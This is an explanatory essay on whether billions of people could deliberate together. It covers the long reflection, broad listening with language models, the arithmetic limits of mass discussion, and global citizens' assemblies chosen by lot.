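# Worldwide deliberation: whether billions of people could reflect together, and the technology for listening to them

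## What a worldwide deliberation would be, and why it has been proposed

In a worldwide deliberation, people everywhere would reason together about what humanity should value and where it should go, before anyone takes irreversible steps. No such process exists. Philosophers who study the long-term future have proposed one as a stage that civilisation ought to pass through. Civic technologists, who build software for public consultation, have made a related proposal based on their experience. They already run digital consultations with thousands of people, and they want tools that would let a society hear from millions of its members continually.

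The philosophers' version is more ambitious. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher then at Oxford, described it in a January 2018 podcast interview, which MichaelA quoted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then hold off from settling the stars, or from building civilisation in any particular way, while it worked on the question of what is valuable. MacAskill imagined "10 billion people, debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years", and called this period the long reflection.

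MacAskill defended the figure by comparing the deliberation to choosing a career, which deserves some thought because so much of a life depends on it. If humanity survives for a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that span as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

Ten billion is more than the number of people now alive, and many people would not want to take part. A commenter on MichaelA's collection raised this worry, and MichaelA guessed that the ten billion might include people who contribute only by keeping the economy running. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who developed the idea furthest, told Andy Fitch in a 2020 interview that there would be a public conversation which people could join if they wished. So the proposal requires only that anyone can join the conversation and that people who don't join could also accept the result.

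### Safety, then reflection, then action

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, Ord described the long reflection as the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, which Ord defines as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security?*). It then reflects on which future would be best, and only afterwards starts building that future. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared this to a household that puts out its fires and installs alarms and sprinklers before it decides how to use the house.

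The case for the middle stage is based on the moral errors of earlier generations. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery as necessary for some people to live well. The notes that 80,000 Hours published with the MacAskill interview also cite Immanuel Kant, an early proponent of universal democracy who thought that women had no place in civil society and that the races differed in moral worth. If such careful thinkers could be confidently wrong about something so large, people today are probably making equally large errors without noticing.

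Later generations could correct past moral errors, as they did by abolishing slavery. Ord is concerned about choices that may not allow correction. A moral mistake in one of these could last as long as humanity does. The examples in the Fitch interview are how to govern a growing number of settled planets, whether to let humans alter their bodies and minds in many different directions, and whether separate civilisations need a constitution to keep them from war.

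The argument also requires, as MacAskill acknowledged, that people can make at least some progress in ethics by thinking about it. Someone who denies this has little reason to wait. Ord's partial answer is that if ethics comes down to what people happen to like, disagreement will persist, and the reflection should then look for the best compromise. That is a more modest goal than finding the truth, but it still takes discussion.

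In the passages of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord says that ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue during the reflection, much as they did during the Renaissance. Humanity would not have to finish reflecting before it acts, but it would have to be confident enough in the broad shape of its aim before each step that could lock in a large part of the future. Proposed durations range from centuries to millions of years, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*. Critics such as Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubt that humanity could reach safety without first making some of the irreversible decisions it is supposed to postpone.

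Ord's interviewer asked whether the long reflection would simply look like politics. Ord agreed that present political discourse falls far short of the standard the reflection would need, and said the aim should be a consensus that people would still endorse a thousand years later, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power today.

### From the long reflection to viatopia

By January 2026 MacAskill had come to treat the long reflection as one example of a broader idea. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains a term from MacAskill's earlier writings. A "viatopia" is an intermediate state that puts society on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The essay compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to survey the terrain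 before they know where to go.

A footnote in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Suppose that outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it, and otherwise a future worth nothing, has an expected value of 60 and qualifies. If the other 40 per cent leads instead to a dystopia worth minus 50, the expected value falls to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, and the society no longer qualifies.

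MacAskill widened the idea for two reasons. First, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, might do so much thinking that the reflection would take little calendar time, so length should not be part of the definition. Second, there may be other routes to a good future. The political philosopher Robert Nozick imagined many communities pursuing different visions of the good life, with everyone free to leave. In MacAskill's variant, the best societies win out over time because individuals choose them, which could work with very little joint discussion. Worldwide deliberation is therefore one of several ways to reach a good future, but MacAskill's provisional list of conditions for the general concept still includes organising collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time.

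Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks the problem needs a breakthrough in understanding how philosophical reasoning should work, one convincing enough that everyone accepts it. This objection is serious, and nobody has answered it. It is still possible to check simpler things, such as whether people heard the opposing case at all and whether the final text matches what they said.

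### Continual listening

The civic technologists start from a complaint about elections. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to 2024, told Open Commons (2026) that an election lets each person upload "a few bits" every four years, while polls cover only topics somebody else has picked. Tang proposes what civic technologists call broad listening. Unlike broadcasting, which lets one person speak to a million, broad listening lets millions of people listen to one another, as Tang explained to Nikkei Asia (2025).

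*Augmented Deliberation*, a chapter of *Plurality*, the book Tang wrote with the economist Glen Weyl, explains why this has taken so long. Printing, radio and the internet made it ever easier to send one message to many people. Taking in many messages stayed hard, because a person has only so much attention. Weyl and Tang expect language models to change this. Participants would write freely, a model would condense what they wrote, and others could read the condensed version and respond.

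Scholars of democracy and AI companies share this hope, though for different reasons. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that AI already allows structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people, where the limit used to be dozens, and that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern it. Weyl and Tang report that Anthropic used Polis, an online tool that maps opinion, to gather principles for steering a model, and that OpenAI funded research on "democratic inputs to AI".

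Broad listening usually deals with matters such as ride-hailing rules and wildfire prevention, whereas a worldwide deliberation would consider the fate of the galaxy. Both proposals trace back to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI could work out what people would want if they had thought longer and better. Tang describes Taiwan's work as a response to that idea, which Tang compares to sending a digital double to the gym, which makes the double stronger but not its owner. Tang wants every step to return to the people themselves. In 2018, MacAskill similarly suggested that AI systems supply arguments while humans keep the judgement about right and wrong, at least at first.

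### Listening, aggregation and deliberation

Suppose forty households share a courtyard and must decide whether to turn it into parking or a garden. Each household gives the building's manager a slip with its view. The manager listens by reading the slips, then aggregates the views, or combines them into one result, by counting 24 for parking and 16 for a garden. Neither step requires any household to learn what another thinks.

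Now suppose the households meet. A woman on the ground floor explains that parked cars would block the only way in for an ambulance, which she has needed twice this year. Some people who wanted parking change their minds, and others propose four spaces and a clear lane. This is deliberation, which Moscrop (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, describes as meeting as moral equals, exchanging reasons, considering evidence and remaining open to changing one's mind. It need not end in agreement. The households might still split 22 to 18, but they would understand what they were deciding.

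Even if every slip in the box had been read and every vote counted correctly, the ambulance would never have come up. A process can succeed at listening and aggregation but fail at deliberation, and the failure is easy to miss because the output, whether a number, a map or a page of text, looks the same either way. Hirokazu Nishio, a Japanese civic technologist, makes a related distinction in *Plurality Tokyo Namerakaigi #2* between gathering opinions to understand the world and deciding something by a vote.

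The gap can be large. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced information and a long weekend of discussion, and then surveys them again. By Fishkin's account, support among participants in a 2011 poll in Japan for moving pensions into individually invested funds fell from 69 per cent to 29 per cent after discussion, mainly because people saw that they would carry the investment risk themselves. A listening system of any size, however accurate, would have recorded only the level of support before discussion.

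The distinction between adding up opinions and deliberating is decisive for the long reflection. An accurate survey of free Athenians in Aristotle's day would have found that most supported slavery. If the purpose is to find moral errors that most people share, adding up what most people think will reproduce them. Deliberation could do better, but it might not. Aristotle spent his career exchanging reasons and still defended slavery. The Athenian discussion excluded enslaved people, who had the most to say about slavery.

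### Mini-publics and Fishkin's trilemma

The usual way to get real deliberation out of a large population is to have a small group, called a mini-public, deliberate on everyone's behalf. Organisers usually choose its members by lot, a method called sortition. They often stratify the lottery so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region.

Taiwan used one against fraudulent investment adverts on social media. As Tang told Open Commons, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, thousands of people volunteered, and a stratified lottery picked 447 of them. They met by video at tables of ten for a long afternoon. Anyone could propose a measure but had to persuade the other nine that they could at least live with it. One resulting proposal was to make platforms liable for losses from adverts that no accountable advertiser had signed. The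 proposals each won more than 85 per cent support and became law within a couple of months. Tang helped to run the exercise and is not a neutral witness, but it led to legislation unusually quickly.

A mini-public leaves out most of the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls mini-publics "lossy representations" of the public, a term from computing, because they keep the outline and drop detail, like a compressed photograph. The loss is extreme at world scale, where an assembly of 10,000 would seat about one person in 800,000. Tang concedes this, and would supplement such an assembly with local meetings and with online tools that take direct input from millions.

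Fishkin's trilemma is the claim that political equality, mass participation and real deliberation are hard to secure together, because familiar institutions that achieve any two tend to lose the third.

| What the institution secures | Familiar example | What it loses, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and deliberation | A mini-public chosen by lot | Mass participation: almost nobody gets a seat |
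| Deliberation and mass participation | Public meetings open to all | Equality: those who turn up are unlike those who don't |
| Equality and mass participation | A referendum | Deliberation: one vote among millions gives little reason to study the question |

The trilemma is an observation about existing institutions and their incentives, not a theorem, and Fishkin thinks new institutions could escape it. Most of the technology on offer is, in effect, an attempt to do so.

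### Four tests

Four questions separate a worldwide deliberation from something that merely resembles one.

1. Who does it reach? This covers both numbers and balance. A platform with fifty million users fails if they are mostly young, urban and online, and so does an assembly that matches the world on paper but has no one in it who speaks for the people a decision would hurt most.

2. Do the participants hear one another? Putting them in the same place is not enough. Tang points out that 447 people in one physical room could not listen to each other, which is why Taiwan used tables of ten and had language models carry viewpoints between them. A sign of failure is that people finish with the same opinions and the same ignorance of the other side's reasons.

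3. Is the result faithful to what they said? Suppose one courtyard slip had read "parking, but only if an ambulance can still get in". A manager in a hurry counts it as a vote for parking, and the condition disappears. A language model that condenses a million comments can do the same thing a million times, in fluent prose that gives no hint of it. The people who wrote the comments are the ones best placed to notice, provided that somebody shows them the result.

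4. Does anyone act on it? Tang says broad listening needs a partner who has committed to answering the results point by point, as local developers, museum curators and others did in Bowling Green, Kentucky, when residents discussed what their town should be like in 2050. For the long reflection, acting on the result would also mean holding back until there is one, which rival governments and companies would have strong reasons not to do.

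## How numbers limit discussion, and four ways around the limit

If each of the world's 8 billion people spoke for one minute, one after another without a break, the speeches would take about 15,200 years. Even the long reflection, with MacAskill's figures of 10 billion people and 10,000 years, would give each person only 32 seconds.

Listening would take even more time in total than speaking. For everyone to hear everyone, each person would have to listen for all 15,200 years. When a group doubles, there are twice as many speeches and twice as many people listening to each one, so total listening time quadruples.

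The classic version of this calculation comes from *On Democracy* (1998) by Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale. Dahl gave every citizen of a self-governing community ten minutes to speak. A village with 100 adults would need two eight-hour days. A town of 10,000 citizens would need 208 such days. If everyone had half an hour instead, the town would need almost two years of steady meetings.

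Dahl knew that most people at a meeting don't want to speak, and quoted a study of Vermont town meetings in which, on average, 19 per cent of eligible voters came and 7 per cent spoke. The few who speak in practice represent the rest, though nothing ensures that they resemble them. Elected representatives face the same limit when they try to listen. A member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to each adult in the district, eight hours a day, would need more than twenty years.

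Dahl drew a "law of time and numbers" from this: the more citizens a democracy has, the less they can take part directly and the more they must delegate. He had already considered electronic communication in a 1984 lecture, *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*. He said that such communication might remove the barrier of distance, but that "the limits set by time are inexorable".

The law holds as long as everyone who takes part must address everyone else. A process can get around it by letting only some people take part, having people address only a few others, passing on reports instead of speeches, or having machines do the listening.

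### A sample deliberates for everyone

Dahl proposed a version of this design in 1970, according to *Dahl’s arguments against an allotted legislature* (2010), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot. The US president, members of Congress, governors and big-city mayors would each have an advisory council of several hundred citizens chosen by lot. Service would be compulsory, with a stipend for those who needed it.

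This design requires the fewest hours of people's time. An assembly of 10,000 people who meet for 16 hours uses 160,000 person-hours, whether it represents a city or the world, because the sample size needed for a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the population.

Holding more assemblies would barely ease the shortage of seats. If a new assembly of 10,000 met every week, seating everyone now alive would take more than 15,000 years. People outside an assembly have not heard the reasons that changed its members' minds, but they still have to accept the result. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, points out that Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion gained its political force only when the public ratified its proposals in a referendum. If a global assembly reached a surprising conclusion and most people rejected it on first hearing, this design would have failed, however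 good the assembly's discussion was.

### Everyone talks at once, in small groups

In a two-hour meeting of ten people, each person can speak for twelve minutes. Humanity would form 800 million groups of ten. A facilitator who ran two sessions a day for 250 days could serve 500 groups, so 1.6 million facilitators could give everyone on Earth one session within a year. Holding all the sessions on one weekend, with each facilitator running four, would take 200 million facilitators.

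Software could do some of this work. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore describes an automated moderator built at Stanford that has run online conversations among seven or eight people. It kept time and shared out speaking turns, and Landemore compares it to a smart clock. Groups that mix languages would also need interpreters. Google's list price for live speech translation, available in more than 70 languages, is about 3.7 cents a minute. One translation running throughout a two-hour session would cost $4.42, or $3.5 billion for 800 million groups.

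However, each participant hears only nine other people. Even if the groups were shuffled every day so that everyone met nine new people, meeting all of humanity would take 2.4 million years.

Arguments can spread much faster than that. Suppose one person has a good argument, everyone who hears it repeats it in their next group, and no two people who know it land in the same group. The argument reaches ten people after one round, a hundred after two, and everyone after ten. If only one in five of those who know it repeats it each time, it needs at least 22 rounds, which is still less than half a year of weekly meetings. But each person can make only a few arguments in twelve minutes of speaking time, so most of those that start in the 800 million groups will never get far, and the ones that spread will be those people like to repeat, which may not be the best.

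### Groups report upward

In the third design, each group of ten sends a delegate with a report to a second-level group, which discusses ten such reports and sends its own report up to the next level. The number of participants shrinks tenfold at each level, so ten levels are enough for the whole world. The Catholic Church used a similar structure, with far fewer levels, for its recent worldwide synod.

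Every report leaves something out. If each one keeps 80 per cent of what mattered in the discussion below it, about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) survives ten levels. If each keeps 95 per cent, 60 per cent survives. Groups of 100 would need only five levels, so about a third would survive even at 80 per cent. But a hundred people can't hold much of a discussion in one room, and each report would have ten times as much to condense.

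This calculation understates the problem because it treats all content as equally likely to get lost. Suppose that 30 per cent of people, spread randomly across the groups, hold some view, and that each group passes on only what at least six of its ten members support. About 5 per cent of the first-level groups would report the view. If the second level applied the same rule to the reports it received, about 160 of its 80 million groups would pass the view on. It would vanish at the third level, so the final report would omit a view held by 2.4 billion people.

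Reports could include minority reasons and head counts as well as majority conclusions, but a report that kept everything would grow tenfold at each level. A more practical safeguard is to send each report back to the group it describes before it goes higher, because members would notice if their main point had disappeared. Every group would need another session, and the check would catch only what was lost at that level.

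### Machines read everything

Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. If each of the world's 8 billion people contributed 10,000 tokens, or roughly an hour of talk, the total would be 80 trillion tokens. Having a model read them all would cost $80 million at a round price of $1 per million tokens.

Actual prices vary widely around that figure. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page in November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for tasks such as sorting and extracting, costs 10 cents per million tokens of input. Reading everyone's contributions once would cost $8 million, or half that if the organisers could wait for batch processing. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells for demanding reasoning, costs $8 per million tokens, for a total of $640 million. The small model is much cheaper, but it may misread the contributions that are hardest to follow.

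These totals assume that the model reads each contribution once. It will usually have to read more, because a model keeps no memory of a conversation between turns, so the software has to send it the whole transcript each time the person replies. Google Cloud says that its live voice service processes and bills past turns again in every new turn. In an interview of 10,000 tokens, split into 20 turns of 500, the model reads 500 tokens at the first turn, 1,000 at the second and 10,000 at the last, for a total of 105,000. Interviewing everyone with Haiku 5.5 would cost $84 million for reading alone, about ten times as much as reading the finished transcripts.

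Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text that the model has already processed. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text and a tenth of the normal price each time the model rereads it. With caching, the reading would cost about $18 million. Writing would cost extra, at five times the price per token of reading.

If every person asked one question about what others thought, and Haiku 5.5 reread all 80 trillion tokens to answer each one, the total cost would be $64 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output. The system would have to answer from a condensed version of the collection.

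Making the condensed version requires a tree again, because no model can take in all 80 trillion tokens of contributions at once. Fable 5.2 can take in a million, which is 100 people's contributions. A machine would therefore summarise contributions in batches of 100 people, then summarise the summaries, and reach a single text after five levels. The upper levels add only about 1 per cent to the cost. But the losses compound as they do with human delegates. If each level kept 80 per cent of what matters, only a third would reach the top.

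### Machine time and human time

Participants' time costs far more than the computing. An hour from each of 8 billion people is 8 billion hours, as much as 4 million people work in a year. Even at $5 an hour, that time is worth $40 billion, which is 5,000 times the cost of reading everyone once with Haiku 5.5 and about 60 times the cost with Fable 5.2.

| Design | Human time for one round | Whom a participant hears |
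|---|---|---|
| A sample of 10,000 meets for 16 hours | 160,000 hours | Some of the other members |
| Everyone meets in tens for two hours | 16 billion hours, plus 1.6 billion for facilitators | Nine people |
| Groups of ten report upward through ten levels | About 18 billion hours | Nine people, and a summary if one comes back down |
| Everyone talks to a machine for an hour | 8 billion hours | Nobody, unless the machine passes something on |

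Cheap machines don't make people read faster. One person's 10,000 tokens take another person about half an hour to read. Someone who read for eight hours a day, every day for sixty years, would get through the contributions of 350,000 people, or one in every 23,000 people in the world.

People's attention is therefore the limit, so a machine that reads everyone's contributions has to choose the tiny part that each person will see. Tang's hope that millions could listen to one another depends on that choice. A system could show people what they already agree with, or what its owners prefer, and they would have no easy way to find out what they had missed.

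### Landemore's case for mass deliberation

Landemore starts from a demanding theory that laws are legitimate only if they come out of public reasoning among equals that includes everyone. But such discussion breaks down between a few dozen and a few hundred people. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered that formal institutions should deliberate, while the wider public talks freely and gives them an agenda. Landemore rejects this because unstructured public talk tends to reproduce existing inequalities of power, and some people are never heard.

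France has tried to give such talk more structure. In 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron's government ran a two-month Great National Debate. About 500,000 people went to some 10,000 local meetings, 21 assemblies chosen by lot met across the country, and the official website received 1.9 million contributions. Landemore estimates that about 1.5 per cent of the population took part directly.

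The results were mixed. The local meetings attracted too many retired people, men and Macron supporters, and very few of the working-class people from the edges of cities who had started the protests. The website let people post but not reply to one another. The organisers had no good way to combine the results of meetings, assemblies, books of grievances and online comments. They tried to connect the local meetings to the regional assemblies with an hour-long slide presentation, but Landemore doubts it influenced anyone.

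Landemore thinks AI could help in two ways. One is an idea from the retired engineer Cyril Velikanov, who imagined hundreds of thousands of people in a single online "room", where algorithms group their proposals and randomly chosen participants evaluate them. Landemore worries that most people would scroll passively and that the volunteers would be unrepresentative.

Landemore prefers many assemblies chosen by lot, with members reshuffled between rounds. In the ideal version, all 67 million French people would join 670,000 assemblies of 100 and keep rotating until everyone had talked to everyone else, which would take about 13,000 years of weekly meetings. Landemore accepts that this would be far too slow and repetitive, and suggests that enrolling 10 to 15 per cent of the population might be enough, much as a referendum can be valid without full turnout. AI would moderate, translate, check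 facts and group similar arguments. It could also detect when people were repeating themselves and carry promising ideas from one assembly to the next, though Landemore warns that it might spread hateful ideas in the same way.

Ten per cent of the world's population is 800 million people, who would meet in 8 million assemblies. Landemore calls the percentage somewhat arbitrary and offers another rule, which is to keep holding assemblies until they have covered a wide enough range of arguments. That rule could require far fewer people. If only one person in a million knows a certain argument, a random draw of 3 million people, or 0.04 per cent of humanity, has a 95 per cent chance of including somebody who knows it. That person must also speak up, and the argument must not be lost in the reporting, but enrolling another 797 million people is a poor way to solve either problem.

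So the case for involving hundreds of millions of people rests mainly on legitimacy and on whatever they gain from taking part. Extra assemblies don't change the result if they all reach the same conclusions, but if their conclusions differ, the verdict of any single assembly is partly luck. The French evidence of agreement is encouraging but thin. Of 18 assemblies, 12 asked for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition, but each drew its members from a different region. Running ten assemblies on one question, with members from the same population, would be a cheap way to learn more.

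### Other meanings of scale

In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025), McKinney and Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, complain that people who talk about deliberation "at scale" rarely explain what they mean. They separate five things:

- scaling out, or bringing more people into one process
- scaling up, or deliberating at higher levels of government, including the global level
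- scaling across, or running more processes on more issues
- scaling deep, or having more influence on decisions and public debate
- scaling in, or improving the quality of the discussion

Nearly all the arithmetic above concerns scaling out. McKinney and Chwalisz fear that using AI to scale out could hollow out deliberation. In their experience, people come to trust one another over coffee or on a walk between venues, and need time to take charge of the agenda. The two don't oppose larger processes, but they see more varied uses for AI, such as translation for scaling up, help with paperwork for scaling across, and spotting missing perspectives for scaling in. They find it least obvious how AI would help with scaling deep, because persuading officials to share power takes many conversations with them.

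A worldwide deliberation would have to scale up and deep as well as out. Dahl was pessimistic about scaling up. International institutions would need citizens who followed global decisions as closely as national ones, public debate across borders, and probably a common identity, which he thought might take generations to develop.

### Earlier hopes for technology

People have expected inventions to solve this problem for more than two centuries. Peixoto's history begins in revolutionary France, where a philosopher speculated that the optical telegraph, a chain of signalling towers, could make self-rule possible in a large republic. In 1919 the *San Francisco Chronicle* claimed that the telephone would revive the spirit of ancient Athens. In the 1980s cable television was expected to bring "teledemocracy". Al Gore promised a "new Athenian Age" from the internet in the 1990s, and civic technology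 platforms raised similar hopes in the 2010s. Peixoto quotes the sociologist Armand Mattelart, who blamed such enthusiasm on a "strange alchemy of cynicism, naïveté, and amnesia".

This record is a good reason for caution, but Weyl and Tang point to a real difference. Language models can take in messages as well as carry them, which is why the fourth design is now affordable.

Peixoto's deeper objection is that advocates seldom explain what involving more people is meant to achieve. *The Algorithmic Hand* lists seven possible benefits: civic skills, less polarisation, inclusion, better statistical representation, collective intelligence, legitimacy and responsive government. Machine reading helps with some of these much more than with others. It can gather knowledge from people whom a small assembly would miss, but it can't give people practice in reasoning with opponents if they never meet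 any.

Peixoto considers responsive government the most important of the seven, and thinks larger numbers could make a result harder to ignore. For that to happen, participants would have to organise afterwards. AI might help them, for example by identifying the days before a close vote when calls to legislators would matter most. Peixoto admits that no such system exists at scale and that better-funded opponents could use the same tools. Agreement alone has often not been enough. Universal background checks for gun buyers, for example, have broad support among Americans of both parties, but the legislation has stalled.

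## Choosing participants and reaching them

Organisers of a worldwide deliberation can draw participants by lot, announce the event and take whoever comes, or offer every person a place individually. A lottery leaves out almost everyone, but does so at random. An open invitation leaves out people who never hear of it, have no free evening or assume it isn't meant for them. Inviting everyone individually leaves out anyone the organisers can't reach, and 2 billion people are still offline.

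### What a random sample can do

If everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone selected takes part, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people asked. About 95 samples in 100 will land within that margin of the true share. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the population in this formula. If the public is evenly split, it is ±3 percentage points for 1,000 people and ±10 points for 100.

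A sample is much worse at including small groups. If a people makes up 1 per cent of humanity, or some 80 million, a randomly drawn assembly of 100 has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. If the world consisted of a hundred such peoples, the assembly would miss 37 of them on average.

In 2021, 100 people from around the world met online in the Global Assembly to discuss the climate crisis. The organisers chose 100 places by lottery, using what Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes as NASA data on population density. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), lists the 49 countries where those places fell. The Democratic Republic of Congo got two seats, while Ethiopia, which has more people, got one. Singapore also got one, but Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, with about 350 million people between them, got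 none. The lottery also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate disasters. Haiti, with 12 million people, had only about a 13 per cent chance of getting a seat.

A larger assembly would mostly solve this. With 1,000 members, the chance of including no one from a people of 80 million drops to 1 in 23,000. The Global Citizens' Assembly, the 2021 assembly's successor, keeps to about 100 members because, according to its *Global assemblies*, a smaller group has better conversations. That is a weak reason, because the 2021 members did most of their talking in groups of four to six, and 200 such groups could talk as well as 20. The harder problems are paying for ten times as many interpreters and local helpers, and getting 1,000 people to agree on one text.

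No assembly can compel people to come, however, so even when a lottery picks whom to invite, the participants partly select themselves. Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by committees of the House of Commons, sent letters to 30,000 households in 2019. Fewer than 1,800 people volunteered, and 110 got seats. Suppose the public splits evenly on a policy, but 8 per cent of its supporters accept an invitation and only 4 per cent of its opponents do. Two thirds of the volunteers will then be supporters, and enlarging the assembly will reduce the margin of error but not this bias.

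### Quotas and their limits

The usual remedy for both problems is to stratify the lottery by reserving seats for each group in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population is then guaranteed one seat in 100.

For the characteristics on the organisers' list, this works well. Local partners of the Global Assembly gathered 675 candidates, and a second lottery picked one from each location so that the members together resembled the world. Curato and colleagues compared the result with the targets:

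| Characteristic | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Don't think climate change is a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

An assembly of 100 people is too small to reserve a seat for every combination of characteristics. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and three answers about climate change (yes, no and don't know) already make 72 combinations, and eight world regions would make 576. Organisers therefore match the assembly to the population on each characteristic separately. The total for each characteristic can then be correct even if, say, every member without schooling is an old man.

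Quotas also make volunteers' chances of selection unequal, because someone from a group that rarely volunteers is almost sure of a seat. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues found that software then in common use gave some volunteers almost no chance. They wrote an algorithm that makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

Neither fix helps with a characteristic that organisers forget or measure badly. About a third of the Global Assembly's members had said climate change was not a global crisis, but Curato and colleagues found no climate denial when they analysed the small-group discussions. They also found no fundamental criticism of capitalism, and little discussion of adapting to a hotter climate, which matters most to poor countries.

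There may never have been any sceptics, or they may have changed their minds or kept quiet. Many members told interviewers that they had known too little about climate change, so their answers to the recruitment question may have meant little. The expert committee that chose the evidence had decided to focus on the next five years, and put aside topics such as degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink. Members also tended to treat the sessions as a class, with the facilitator as teacher, which may have made them less willing to disagree. Repeating the recruitment question in a secret ballot every week would help show which of these happened.

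### Three worldwide trials

The Danish Board of Technology, which organises public consultations, coordinated the first large attempt at worldwide deliberation, World Wide Views. About 4,000 people in 38 countries spent 26 September 2009 discussing climate policy. The Board and its partners repeated the exercise on biodiversity in 2012 and on climate and energy in 2015, when about 10,000 people in 76 countries took part. In each country a local partner used whatever method it could manage to recruit around 100 people who were meant to reflect the population. Everyone received the same information in a local language, talked at tables with a moderator and voted on the same questions.

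This design needs hardly any interpreters, because people talk only with their compatriots. It also means that Danish participants learned nothing from Bangladeshi participants except their vote percentages. Meetings were about the same size in small and large countries, so simply adding up the votes would give people in small countries many times more weight than people in large ones. In 2009 about nine in ten participants wanted an urgent deal at that year's Copenhagen climate summit, which ended without a binding treaty.

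The Global Assembly put people from different countries into the same conversation. Its members met on Zoom for 68 hours over 11 weeks and wrote a People's Declaration, which the organisers took to COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. English was the common language, and "community hosts" did most of the work of including people who didn't speak it. These hosts were local organisations near the chosen points that recruited the candidates and then helped the person selected take part.

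The first lottery selected places at random, but hosts often did not choose candidates at random. Each host had to find a handful of people within 200 kilometres of a point, an area almost as large as England. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, but some members told the evaluators that they knew their host from a language course or work in civil society, and others called the host a friend. Lockdowns had ruled out knocking on doors in many places. A host in Latin America said that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous, so "you have to find people who are in your life".

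Curato and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this. They point out that everybody knows everybody in a close-knit community, and ask whether a good lottery has to be impersonal. They may have a fair point about villages, but an organisation that agrees to host a climate assembly probably has friends who care about the climate, which could be another reason the discussions lacked sceptics. Organisers could check by asking members a few questions that played no part in their selection, such as whether they trust their government or have ever worked with a charity, and comparing the answers with those in a good national survey.

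The evaluation has limits, since its lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and the team deliberately concentrated its interviews on disadvantaged members. Neither limit would explain why the evaluation was so critical. The team concluded that the assembly had been better at collective learning than at collective deliberation, and that it had taken a first step into climate diplomacy but struggled to influence the negotiations.

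The Global Citizens' Assembly changed several of these rules. According to its *The Civic Assembly*, the September 2025 lottery capped the seats for each country and UN region, required at least 60 countries, and gave slightly better odds to places vulnerable to climate change. Each host then sought five to ten candidates. The 105 members met online for 42 hours between 17 January and 14 March 2026 to discuss how to feed everyone while dealing with climate change. They met in working groups arranged by time zone.

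The assembly's members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 per cent support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). One would direct at least three quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practices. Another would protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming together. Support for that position shifted by 29 points during the discussions, including among people from livestock-farming communities. Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which supports the assembly, wrote the account and says that "nobody engineered" the shift.

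Such agreement among strangers from 60 countries is impressive if it came from hearing one another's reasons. But a narrow choice of candidates and experts could produce the same agreement, and may have done so in the 2021 discussions. The best way to find out would be to hold a second assembly on the same question, with different hosts and a different expert committee. Even if the 105 participants had been a perfect random sample, 85 per cent support among them would only have implied support of between about 78 and 92 per cent among similarly informed people.

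| Trial | People and countries | Recruitment | Time | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views, 2009 | About 4,000 in 38 | National partners, by varying methods | One day | Local, with no talk across borders |
| World Wide Views, 2015 | About 10,000 in 76 | The same | One day | The same |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 in 49 | Lottery of places, hosts find candidates, second lottery | 68 hours | English, with local translators |
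| Global Citizens' Assembly, 2026 | 105 in about 60 | The same, with country caps and a climate weighting | 42 hours | Translation through hosts |

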